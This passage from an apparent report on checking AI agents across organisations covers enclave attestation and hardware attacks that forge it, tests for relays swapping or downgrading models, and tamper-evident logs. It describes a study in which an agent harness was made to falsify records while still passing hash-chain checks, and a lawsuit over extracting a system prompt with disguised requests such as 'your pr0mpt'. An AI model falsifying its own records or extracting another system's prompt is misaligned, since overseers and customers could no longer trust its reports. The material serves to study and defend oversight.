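The prototype also lacked two parts of the design: the hardware privilege levels that isolate agents from the platform's own software, and the trusted boot that measures the platform's software as it starts. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the missing isolation would add less than 0.03% to a task's duration. They also used an automated prover to show that if a user accepts the final report, the result came from a genuine Omega machine. The proof assumes that the chips' reports are sound, and it covers the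 protocol but not the prototype's code.

Omega suits models whose weights the operator can load. A company that rents a closed model would need the developer to install it on a machine running Omega, or to run an equivalent machine. Omega can require attestation from an external tool's server and block calls that break Omega's policy, but it cannot ensure that an attested tool returns truthful answers.

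Related designs cover other parts of the chain. AttestMCP adds signed statements of capability to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to tools. Without them, any MCP server can claim any permissions. CAEC uses a feature of newer Arm chips to let agents in separate enclaves share memory after they have attested to each other. When two enclaves shared one model, total memory use fell by 16.6–28.3%. BlockA2A pairs enclave reports with a blockchain record of what agents did. Forough and colleagues compared these systems with Omega and concluded that no established framework yet combines such pieces from end to end.

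Zhou's certificate requires no enclave. It contains the model's name and a single hash of the tool list, which records each tool's version, code hash and permissions. A verifier recomputes the hash before granting access, and checking the certificate chain takes about 0.1 milliseconds. The verifier needs the current tool list to do this, but if the company supplies the list, it can supply an old one. For closed-source tools, Zhou hashes only the public description, so the tool's owner can change the code without affecting the certificate as long as the description stays the same. Showing outsiders the full list also puts the company at a commercial disadvantage, since it reveals which tools and model the company uses.

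### Attacks on enclaves

All of these designs fail if someone can extract a chip's signing key or alter protected memory. In autumn 2025, three research teams did so on servers they could physically handle. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven, the University of Birmingham and Durham University, used about $50 of equipment to defeat the memory protection of Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered an SGX attestation key for under $1,000.

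TEE.fail, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, also cost under $1,000 and worked on newer servers with TDX and SEV-SNP. The team recovered attestation keys from Intel machines and showed that forged reports could make a workload appear to have Nvidia's GPU protection when it had none. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. Bodea and colleagues also exclude such attacks from Omega's guarantees.

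That exclusion matters more between organisations than within one. Enclaves became popular for protecting customers' data from a cloud provider. Here, the supplier wants evidence about the company. If the company owns the server, it has physical access and may have a motive to cheat. Anyone with a stolen key could sign false reports about software on any machine until the chip maker revoked the key. The supplier can reduce this risk by accepting only enclaves in a data centre that the company does not control, but must then trust the data centre's operator.

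Other attacks need no physical access. In October 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published RMPocalypse, which let someone in control of a server's host software break SEV-SNP's protections and forge attestation reports without special equipment. AMD treated it as a flaw in its product and released fixes. A verifier that checks firmware versions can reject machines that lack a fix, if its list of versions is up to date.

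Design shortcuts can also weaken the protection that secure hardware provides. Some systems save time by keeping only part of a model in an enclave and disguising the rest. Forough and colleagues describe a February 2026 attack on a widely used shortcut of this kind. The attack recovered the secret weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. It did not forge an attestation report, but a supplier should still ask which parts of a system an "enclave-protected" label covers.

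### Detecting a swapped model from its outputs

If the model's host offers no attestation, a tester can compare the model's answers with those of a genuine copy. The company can do this more easily than the supplier, because it holds the account and can send the model exact prompts. The supplier usually sees only the agent's messages, which the company's instructions and tools have shaped. It may therefore have to rely on the company's signed test results or commission its own tests.

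Some resellers do seem to swap in a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited three "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models without saying where their answers come from. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's style of answering with those of known models, and three more differed substantially from the official service. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a medical benchmark through Google, but around 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can support a finding about which model is running but cannot prove it, and they do not extend their results to the 14 other shadow services they identified.

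Small changes are much harder to detect. A provider can quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision to save memory and computing time. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, but accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed the model family at best, and a system prompt could often make it give a false name. Quantised and original models mostly scored too similarly on standard benchmarks to tell them apart.

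Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same source. It had some success with larger models until the provider mixed genuine and substitute answers. When a fifth of the answers came from the substitute, the test flagged the mixture no more often than it would have flagged genuine answers alone. Exact comparison would wrongly flag genuine models. Across 100 prompts, with randomness switched off, the outputs of commercial services never fully matched those of a local copy of the same model, probably because small differences in hardware and software changed some words.

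The probabilities a model assigns to each word gave a stronger signal. But providers can withhold them, and the tester needs a reference copy of the model.

#### Tests from late 2026

Newer tests do well on a more limited problem. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the biases models show when asked to choose at random. Asked to pick a number from a list, one model may choose 7 most often and another 42. The test sends each of five such prompts 50 times, for 250 requests in all, and compares the counts with a stored reference of 1,000 answers per prompt from the official service.

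For each prompt, a chi-squared test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both services run the same model in the same way. The method converts each *p*-value to tan[π(½ − *p*)] and averages the results. A very small *p*-value becomes a very large number, so one revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones.

Miao and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 recent models. For four of the claimed models, they also compared results with different numbers of requests. With 250 requests, the test was right over 99.5% of the time for these four. With 50, accuracy fell to about 92% for GLM 5.3 and 98% for a DeepSeek model. An audit cost less than five US cents, plus up to 96 cents to build a reference that later audits can reuse.

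The pairings all involved different models, so the result does not show whether the method can detect a quantised copy. A relay (a reseller that passes requests on to a model's host) could also recognise the five prompts and send only those to the genuine model. With agents, changes to the system prompt or other settings can trigger an alarm even when the model is the right one. A supplier that sent these prompts to the renewal agent would be testing the model and the company's instructions together, so it would need a reference from an agent with the same instructions.

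Many models let customers pay for more reasoning, and a relay could also run the right model but quietly lower that setting. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents a way to detect this without a reference copy. The test sends the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid setting and once at a lower one. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and there is only a 0.8% chance that the paid setting gives the better answer seven times in a row.

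The test starts with a stake and bets a fraction *f* of it on the paid answer each time. A win multiplies the stake by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and a tie leaves it unchanged. In a fair game, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most one in twenty. This kind of rule lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough while keeping the risk of a false certificate below 5%.

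The method could certify 20 of 27 models, in one case with only 14 requests. On a relay the researchers controlled, it certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of the downgraded ones. Six of seven commercial relays failed at least one audit. Some had raised the effort level of low-effort requests, which increases the bill when customers pay by the word. A certificate shows that the relay put more effort into the paid request than into the comparison request, but not necessarily the full effort the customer paid for. A relay that cut "maximum" to "high" could still pass if the comparison request was set to "low".

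### Repeating the computation

A stricter check reruns the agent's work on a trusted copy of the model. Models normally choose each token, a word or part of one, with some randomness, so two honest runs differ. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove most of that freedom by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed. The checker feeds the provider's text through its own copy and scores each token:

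score = (ℓ[*a*] + *T*·*g*[*a*]) − (ℓ[*b*] + *T*·*g*[*b*])

Here *a* is the token the checker's copy would have chosen and *b* is the token the provider sent. ℓ is the model's raw preference for a token, *g* is the random noise fixed by the seed, and *T* is the temperature, which sets how much the noise counts. The score is zero when the tokens match, as over 98% did in honest runs. Otherwise, it grows with how strongly the checker's copy favours *a* over *b*.

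The scores, averaged over 300 tokens, distinguished a model quantised to 4 bits from the original with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance). Cai and colleagues' classifiers missed this kind of change. A second version needs only two tokens, but the provider has to send compressed records of the model's internal state for comparison.

Small changes became harder to detect when the two sides used different GPUs. For one Qwen model, Karvonen and colleagues had trouble telling a slightly raised temperature from ordinary hardware differences. Access is a larger obstacle for the supplier, because only a closed model's developer, or a party it trusts, can do the rerun. Anyone can hold a trusted copy of an open-weight model, and can avoid the need for a shared seed by setting the temperature to zero.

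Zhou tried a rougher version that works through ordinary commercial access. Zhou sent 100 prompts to nine models from seven providers, ten times each at temperature zero, and compared the answers character by character. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.538 between answers from the same model and 0.114 between answers from different models. Same-model scores varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 at 0.169.

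A single comparison is therefore weak evidence. At the best threshold over all nine models, the false-alarm and missed-swap rates added up to about 43%. Repeating the comparison helps when the model is consistent. Zhou also trained altered versions of three small open models with hidden triggers, and replaying ten prompts detected the altered versions about 99% of the time on average.

Zhou derives an upper limit on how often a swapped model could fail a test that it has passed repeatedly. If it passes *n* independent tests, then with confidence 1 − α it would fail the same test on at most a fraction 1 − α^(1/*n*) of requests. At 99% confidence, this limit is about 9% of requests after 50 passes and 2.3% after 200. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real requests and that the agent cannot recognise them. Even if both assumptions hold, the 9% of requests that could fail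 might include every order above a certain price.

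## Can separate organisations' records be joined and trusted?

Hardware reports and output tests describe the agent as it runs now. To find out where its model and tools came from, or what it did before the order arrived, the supplier has to rely on records written mostly by other organisations.

### Where the parts came from

A developer can sign a model before releasing it. Under a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the developer's software hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that their files match the ones the developer signed. The signature does not show how the developer trained the model, whether the model is safe, or whether a particular company's agent is running it. If a developer offers a model only through its own servers, outsiders have no files to check.

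A build record covers ordinary software, such as the agent's ordering tool. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for these records, and it uses another project's format, in-toto, for signed statements. As *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains, a SLSA record lists the service that built the software, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components. The supplier could use it to confirm that the ordering tool came from the published source code and not from a modified copy. But the build service supplies the record, so a compromised service could produce a false one.

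An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets, licence and base model. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* how they extended SPDX, an international standard for lists of software components, to cover datasets and training. A signature on such a list identifies who vouches for it, but the publisher can still leave a dataset out.

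There is little evidence of how much developers use these records. Nvidia signs the models in its NGC catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up signature checks on model downloads by hand, so a valid signature may go unchecked.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated a component list for each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a large public library of models, using the information on each model's page (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, 2026). The lists scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness. About 73% included a licence, but only 39% named any datasets. Because the researchers made the lists themselves, the scores measure how much information developers publish, not how many developers supply their own lists.

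A developer's signature also stops applying when someone changes the model. Many people run a quantised copy, usually made by someone other than the developer. That person can sign the copy, but their signature would be just as valid on a copy with a backdoor. To check that a copy was converted faithfully from the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) looked for the details this requires in 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of one popular format. None recorded the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings. In a trial on four repositories that disclosed their other inputs, they could not reproduce the usual 4-bit files from the published details. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight files matched bit for bit. Publishers could therefore make many of these copies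 checkable by disclosing a little more.

### How a hash chain exposes an alteration

An agent's log can link its entries by storing in each one the hash of the previous entry. Software then hashes the whole entry, including that link. In this example, the renewal agent orders a service for $9,600 although a manager approved only $9,000. Someone later changes the approval to $10,000 to hide the mistake. The four-character hashes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

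| Entry | Content | Previous hash in the entry | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the price list | None | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Manager approves up to $9,000, later changed to $10,000 | 7c1e | b93a | e05f |
| 3 | Agent orders one year for $9,600 | b93a | 41d8 | 41d8 |

The new text gives entry 2 the hash e05f, but entry 3 still contains b93a. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will see the mismatch.

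This catches a clumsy forger, or an outsider without the signing key. But the company itself can put e05f into entry 3, recompute that entry's hash and sign everything again, and the new chain will pass every check. To prevent this, the company has to give someone else the latest hash before it has a reason to cheat. If the supplier received 41d8 with the order, the company cannot later produce a different three-entry log that ends in the same value.

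Nguyen and Husain's design includes a log of this kind. Each organisation records the actions it allows, with the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the tool's arguments. An auditor who later obtains the original order can hash it and compare the result with the logged hash. The organisation signs the entries with its certificate authority's key, so anyone who stole that key could forge both log entries and agent certificates.

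### Proving one entry without showing the rest

A chain is awkward when the supplier wants to check a single entry. To connect entry 2 to the latest hash, the supplier needs every later entry, or at least a hash of each. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries:

1. The log's software hashes each entry, giving A, B, C and D.
2. It hashes A and B together to give AB, and C and D together to give CD.
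3. It hashes AB and CD together to give a single value, the root, which the log's operator signs.

To prove that the third entry belongs to the log, the company shows the supplier that entry, together with D and AB. The supplier hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result equals the signed root, the entry is in the log. The supplier has seen only one entry and two hashes, but it could still test guesses about the fourth entry against D. If entries are predictable, the company should therefore add a random value to each before hashing it.

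Doubling the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof. For a log of one million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With 32-byte hashes, that is 640 bytes.

A similar short proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the current log begins with an earlier version of it. The supplier can keep the root it received in January and check in June that the company has only added entries since. Neither proof shows that the company logged everything.

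### Valid logs that do not fit together

Suppose the company's agent hands the renewal to a procurement firm's agent, which places the order. The company logs job 7781, the procurement firm logs customer request 52, and the supplier logs order 9034. All three logs pass their checks, but unless they share something that links these entries, nobody can show that job 7781 led to order 9034. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. It prevents the organisations from reconstructing an incident even when each has kept good records.

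Their remedy starts with a shared identity system that links every agent to a person or organisation that any participant can check. Each participant then signs the records of what its own agents did, and the participants combine these records in a shared log that would expose later alterations. Reid and colleagues warn that without the shared identities, the reconstructed history could point to an agent that belongs to none of the participants. They propose this for organisations that have already agreed on common rules, and they did not build or test it.

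The records must also show which event caused which. Li and Xia use shared request numbers and have each entry identify the event that led to it. The supplier's entry for order 9034 would then point to the procurement firm's request, and the entry for that request would point to the company's job. Timestamps are unreliable for this purpose because clocks differ and messages can arrive late.

### Two designs for joined records

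*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu et al., 2025) proposes a log for tracing work through a series of agents. Each agent signs its actions, and the log stores them in a Merkle tree. Before accepting work, an agent checks the earlier agents' signatures and obtains inclusion proofs for their actions. It refuses to continue if a signature fails or a proof is missing. A separate proof server can check several organisations' logs and sign a compact summary for outsiders. The summary saves outsiders from checking the logs themselves, but only if they trust the server.

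The worked example is an application to FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for government use. An official approves the system's boundaries. One agent then lists the equipment inside them, another scans it for weaknesses, and a third assembles the security plan. People approve the equipment list, the remaining risks and the plan, and each approval enters the log as a signed event. An outside assessor can trace the plan back to the scan and the official's first approval.

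An agent in this system could skip scanning a machine, sign a clean report for it and pass every check, so Malkapuram and colleagues go too far when they say that agents cannot fabricate evidence without detection. The formulas in the paper's example combine each event with the previous root, which produces a simple chain instead of the tree described elsewhere in the paper. The paper reports no prototype or measurements, so the resources needed to run such a log across organisations are unknown.

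Li and Xia propose a different arrangement, the evidence envelope. It holds the records of one action, such as the renewal, without requiring everyone to use the same log. The envelope starts with a manifest that fixes the participants, the action, who will rely on the evidence and for what purpose. Nobody can edit the manifest, so a correction creates a new version that refers to the old one.

Each organisation then adds its own signed attestations. The company attests to the agent's authority, and the supplier attests to its decision to accept the order and what its systems did. Later attestations can report a revocation, an assessment or a challenge. No organisation can overwrite another's attestations, so if the company's log records that it blocked the order but the supplier's log records a completed renewal, both accounts stay in the envelope for whoever settles the dispute.

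The supplier first checks the manifest and signatures. Next, it checks the limits of the authority, the authority's status when the order arrived, the links between events and any declared gaps. It can then accept the claim, reject it, mark it uncertain or pass it to an agreed dispute procedure. If the company supplies only a document's hash, the document still counts as missing.

The envelope is a conceptual design without a prototype. Li and Xia worked through three scenarios on paper and wrote a plan for testing future implementations. In one proposed test, a system receives a false report with a genuine signature, and an independent record that contradicts the report. The system fails if it accepts the report. The paper gives no results from these tests and no estimate of running costs.

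### Why a log needs a second writer

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested what happens when the logging software is dishonest. They studied harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls and usually write the record of the run. They audited 16 agent frameworks, and none let an outsider check that record without trusting the software that wrote it.

The researchers added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its records. In 14 runs the harness left out a model reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had falsified each entry before hashing it.

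Records can also be wrong without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects the message and logs neither it nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

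Careful reading did not reliably identify altered records. One AI examiner flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, caught 37% of altered records.

Dai and colleagues then kept a second ledger, outside the harness, of the messages to and from the model and the programs that ran. An event that appeared in only one ledger suggested that it had been left out of the other or made up. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed before the runs, comparing the ledgers caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

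These results assume that whoever runs the ledger is honest. The researchers ran it themselves in a sandbox they controlled. If the company ran both the harness and the ledger, the supplier would still have to trust the company. The model's host might be a better second writer, since its stored copies of the calls matched the researchers' ledger exactly. However, the host would not see everything the agent's tools did.

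Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that better signatures cannot replace a second record. Suppose a company states that a person approved every email its agent sent in March, and its log contains three approved emails. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may have sent a fourth without approval and not logged it. The log, its signatures and any hashes that outsiders hold would be identical in both cases. A check that uses only the log must therefore give the same result in both cases, so it cannot safely confirm the company's statement.

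A statement that an agent sent only approved emails is easier to disprove than to confirm. One email from the agent in an independent record disproves it if a complete register of approvals has no approval for that email. To confirm the statement, an auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any unapproved email.

Even a clear mismatch may not show who was responsible. In an example Zhao and colleagues built from invented records, the agent's log shows three emails and the mail gateway's records show four. A person may have sent the fourth from the same account, so the correct verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging in many high-risk AI systems from December 2027, but Zhao and colleagues note that it does not specify which records would settle a given claim.

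### Receipts from the other side

In dealings between organisations, the counterparty is an obvious choice to write a second record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a system in which the service that receives a request signs a receipt for it. The agent's access token contains the owner's public encryption key. After handling the renewal, the supplier would write a receipt with the time, the outcome and hashes of the request and response. It would encrypt the receipt, sign it and publish it in a public log, where only the company could read its contents. The company could find the receipt by searching for the hash of the token.

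This protects the company from a faulty agent or a dishonest firm that hosts the agent. It helps less when the company itself is under suspicion, because an auditor needs the company's help to read the receipts.

On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Figuera used a simulated log inside the same program, so these times exclude network delays. Services have little reason to produce receipts for someone else's agent, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

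Sello cannot reveal an action that never reached a participating service, and a service that colludes with the agent's operator can sign a false receipt. A log's search service could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would still pass its checks. The owner can defend against these omissions by downloading the entire log, or by having services publish each receipt in several logs.

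### Different histories for different partners

A dishonest company could also keep two versions of its log. It might show the supplier one in which a manager approved the renewal, and its insurer another in which the agent acted alone. Each version would have a valid root and valid inclusion proofs. If the supplier and insurer compared the roots for the same log size, they would find two different values signed by the company, which is strong evidence of cheating. But they may not know that they both rely on the log.

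A public log with independent witnesses makes the comparison routine. Whenever the log grows, the witnesses obtain a consistency proof and sign the new root only if the proof shows that it extends the last root they signed. The supplier and insurer accept only roots with enough of these signatures. Public logs of website certificates use the same tree structure. The witnesses do not need to read the entries, so they cannot tell whether an entry is true or whether one is missing.

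The table compares this kind of log with outside evidence from the supplier's records and from an independent observer, such as a gateway that every message must pass through.

| What the company does | Supplier's own record | Independent observer | Public log with witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs a false event | Catches a false account of its dealings with the supplier | Catches it if the real event would have passed through the observer | Does not catch it |
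| Leaves an event out | Catches missing dealings with the supplier | Catches missing events that passed through the observer | Catches a later deletion, but not an event that never entered the log |
| Shows partners different histories | Catches it only if partners compare what they received | Catches it where one version conflicts with what the observer saw | Catches it if partners use the same log and enough witnesses are honest |

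None of these methods can detect a false account if all the accepted sources agree on it. They are also weak for events inside the company. For example, the supplier has its own record of the order, but not of whether a manager at the company approved it.

The email example from Zhao and colleagues shows how a company could strengthen that evidence. The agent's chat window records that a user clicked to confirm an email, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. The click does not count under the company's policy, which requires an approval from that server before the email is sent, naming the exact recipient and attachment. An agent that invents a click in its own log still could not create an approval on a server outside its control. But the supplier still has to trust the company's managers if they control that server.

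## Why do organisations withhold evidence about their agents?

To pass the checks described so far, the company would have to show the supplier its system prompt, its tool list, the name of the firm that hosts its model and much of its log. The supplier needs this material to judge one order, but a rival could use it to copy the agent, an attacker to find a way to break in, and the supplier to charge more. The company has to weigh the business it would win by sharing the evidence against the harm that readers could do with it.

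### What the evidence gives away

A system prompt can contain months of work, which gives its owner a reason to keep it secret. *PromptCOS* (2025), a paper on tracing copied prompts, argues that a rival who steals one can reproduce an application without paying to develop it. In February 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, alleging that it had tried to obtain OpenEvidence's "full prompt with exemplars" by typing disguised requests into its product. One request asked whether a drug belonged to a class of antibiotics and then asked for "your pr0mpt". The complaint also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

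Pathway replied that questioning a public product is lawful reverse engineering, according to a post on JD Supra. OpenEvidence dropped the suit that October, after a defendant in one of its other cases bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025), so the accusations remain allegations. A company that cannot count on trade secret law to protect its prompt has more reason to keep it secret.

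Evidence can also identify a company's suppliers. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. According to OnMSFT, the announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection after users noticed references to Kimi. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes a Cursor executive as saying that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. Cursor later published its training recipe, although *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists the additional training data for the next version as undisclosed. Companies may withhold a supplier's name because customers who know it can estimate what the service costs to run, or buy from the supplier directly, but this is an inference, and the case does not show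 why Cursor left the name out.

Organisations can also justify withholding evidence on security grounds. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that system prompts contain business logic and safety limits, which an attacker can use to design an attack on that agent. Logs carry a similar risk. In 2025, attackers using stolen Drift tokens searched customer records for passwords and keys, and an agent's log may contain both.

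Organisations have plausible motives for withholding customer data and failure rates, but these motives are poorly documented. A log of an agent's work may include messages that the company has promised its customers it will keep private. A company that publishes an 8% failure rate may lose buyers to a competitor that publishes nothing, even if the competitor's agent fails more often.

Records can also help an opponent in court. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an annual survey of what AI developers disclose, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that companies are especially secretive about their training data. They also mention that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit while copyright litigation over such data continued, but they do not show that fear of lawsuits caused the secrecy. Withholding evidence can bring legal trouble too. Staufer and colleagues report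 that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent.

### If nobody can prove quality

Secrecy can hurt organisations with good agents. The economist George Akerlof explained why in 1970, using the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose a reliable agent is worth $10 a job to buyers and costs $8 to run, while an unreliable one is worth $4 and costs $3. Half the agents are reliable, but buyers can't tell which, so they pay at most the average value of $7. Providers of reliable agents would lose $1 on every job, so they leave. Buyers then expect only unreliable agents and offer at most $4. Trade in reliable agents stops, even though buyers value them at more than they cost to run.

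Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that agent networks are such a market. An A2A agent card or an MCP tool description tells other agents how to send a task. Neither has a field for how often the result is correct, on which kinds of input, what evidence supports the claim or when it expires. A provider that spends money on testing therefore publishes the same card as one that does not, and earns no more for it.

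Mittal's example is an agent that summarises contract clauses. It runs on a cheap model and returns fluent text that confuses which party must compensate the other. The calling agent receives no error message, so it puts the summary into the final document. Such mistakes accumulate when agents pass work to one another. If three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time, the final result is right about 61% of the time (0.85³).

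The market improves if a false claim costs a provider more than it earns, because honest advertising then pays better. The cost includes keeping the claim up through tests and losing business later. Mittal proposes raising it with published test evidence, trial tasks, reputation scores and outside attesters, who need safeguards of their own.

The paper is conceptual and contains no new measurements. It also describes a network of strangers, so its prediction is weaker for a cloud supplier and a customer with a yearly contract, who know each other's past conduct and can go to court. Reputation works only if providers keep the same identity long enough to build a history.

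### If proof is free

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached the opposite result in separate papers in 1981. They assumed that organisations can prove their quality at no cost and that buyers know this.

Suppose four agents have test scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. If all four operators keep quiet, buyers assume the average, 60. The operators with 90 and 70 do better by showing their scores. Buyers now assume an average of 40 for the two silent ones, so the operator with 50 shows its score as well. Only the agent with 30 is left, and buyers can work out its score from its operator's silence. Economists call this process unravelling.

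Unlike Akerlof's buyers, who have only claims to go on, buyers in the 1981 papers can ask for proof. Reliable attestation should therefore make the market for agents less like Akerlof's market for lemons and encourage organisations to disclose their evidence. But unravelling also depends on conditions that often fail for agents. Disclosing proof must cost nothing, and buyers must know that every organisation has it. Buyers must also reward each small improvement, as Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) explain in *Withholding Verifiable Information*.

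### When silence pays

Robert Verrecchia analysed costly disclosure in 1983. Suppose quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. Disclosure has a cost *c*, measured in the same units, which could include an auditor's fee and the business lost to rivals who read the evidence.

If every organisation below some threshold *t* stays silent, the silent ones have an average quality of *t*/2, and buyers pay that much. An organisation exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

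*t* − *c* = *t*/2, so *t* = 2*c*

In 1985, Ronald Dye considered a case where disclosure is again free, but some organisations have no evidence and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose half of them are in this position. An organisation with evidence shows it whenever its own quality exceeds the quality buyers assume silent organisations have, so the threshold *t* equals that assumed quality.

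The silent group has two parts. Half of all organisations have no evidence, and their average quality is ½. A further *t*/2 of all organisations are hiding a quality below *t*, with an average of *t*/2. The average over the whole silent group is therefore:

*t* = (½ · ½ + *t*/2 · *t*/2) ÷ (½ + *t*/2)

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, which gives *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) gives a formula that combines the two obstacles. The last row of the table applies it.

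| Situation | Organisations with evidence that stay silent | Quality buyers assume when they see silence |
|---|---|---|
| Free, and everyone has evidence | None, except perhaps the very worst | 0 |
| Cost of 0.1 | Those below 0.20 (20%) | 0.10 |
| Cost of 0.3 | Those below 0.60 (60%) | 0.30 |
| Cost of 0.5 or more | All | 0.50 |
| Free, but half have no evidence | Those below 0.41 (41%) | 0.41 |
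| Cost of 0.1, and half have no evidence | Those below 0.52 (52%) | 0.42 |

If disclosure costs 0.3, an organisation with quality 0.55 stays silent, because disclosing would leave it with only 0.25. Buyers then treat it the same as an organisation with quality 0.05. They pay the right price on average, but they cannot tell a decent agent from a terrible one.

Dye's obstacle currently fits agents well. A company may have no hardware report to show because its model's host does not offer the equipment, and the supplier cannot easily tell this apart from a refusal to share one. This excuse becomes less plausible as more hosts offer the equipment. If only one organisation in ten lacked evidence, the threshold in the same calculation would fall from 0.41 to 0.24.

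#### When buyers do not know the cost

A supplier usually cannot tell whether a company refuses to disclose evidence because its results are bad or because its prompt is valuable. Bertomeu and colleagues model this by giving each organisation its own disclosure cost, which buyers cannot see. An organisation discloses if its quality minus this cost is at least the price buyers pay when an organisation stays silent. Verrecchia's model is the special case in which every organisation has the same cost, while in Dye's model the cost is either zero or infinite.

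Organisations disclose less when disclosure costs more. Greater uncertainty about the cost also reduces disclosure if the average cost is low or the uncertainty is already large. But if extremely bad outcomes are common enough, buyers become so suspicious of silence that organisations disclose despite the cost. This could favour disclosure for agents that handle large payments, where one failure might be very expensive.

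Bertomeu and colleagues fitted their model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether listed companies forecast their own earnings. In the fitted model, a company whose earnings match analysts' expectations has about a 34% chance of issuing a forecast, and one that beats them by one standard deviation has only about a 38% chance. Investors treated silence as a sign of earnings just 0.11 standard deviations below expectations. The estimated costs varied widely between companies, so investors could infer little from any one company's silence.

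These estimates come from earnings forecasts, and disclosure about agents may differ. They also assume that a company's disclosure cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the data fit many combinations of costs. Still, the estimates cast doubt on the idea that buyers will punish silence severely enough to make every company disclose.

### Showing only the flattering part

Organisations can also disclose selectively. Suppose the supplier gives an agent full access if it expects the agent's quality to be at least 0.75. Every organisation whose agent is above 0.5 could prove only that its quality is "at least 0.5". The average quality in this group is 0.75, so the supplier accepts them all, including the half that fall below its standard. Organisations with agents above 0.75 gain nothing by proving more, because they already have access.

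The numbers come from an example by Shishkin and colleagues, in which a seller persuades a buyer to take a product with an add-on. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome in their model, so it does not predict which outcome will occur. A supplier can protect itself by asking for proof of the exact level it requires and rejecting anything vaguer.

A company could hide an agent's serious failure by starting the agent's record just after it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) analyses a similar choice by hedge funds that trade privately before they accept outside money. Investors don't know when the private trading began, so a manager can leave out early losses. Investors in the model allow for this, and managers sometimes include early losses because a very short record looks suspicious. A supplier could limit the problem by requiring a log with a known start date,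 which a public log with witnesses can establish.

### Rivals and hard bargainers

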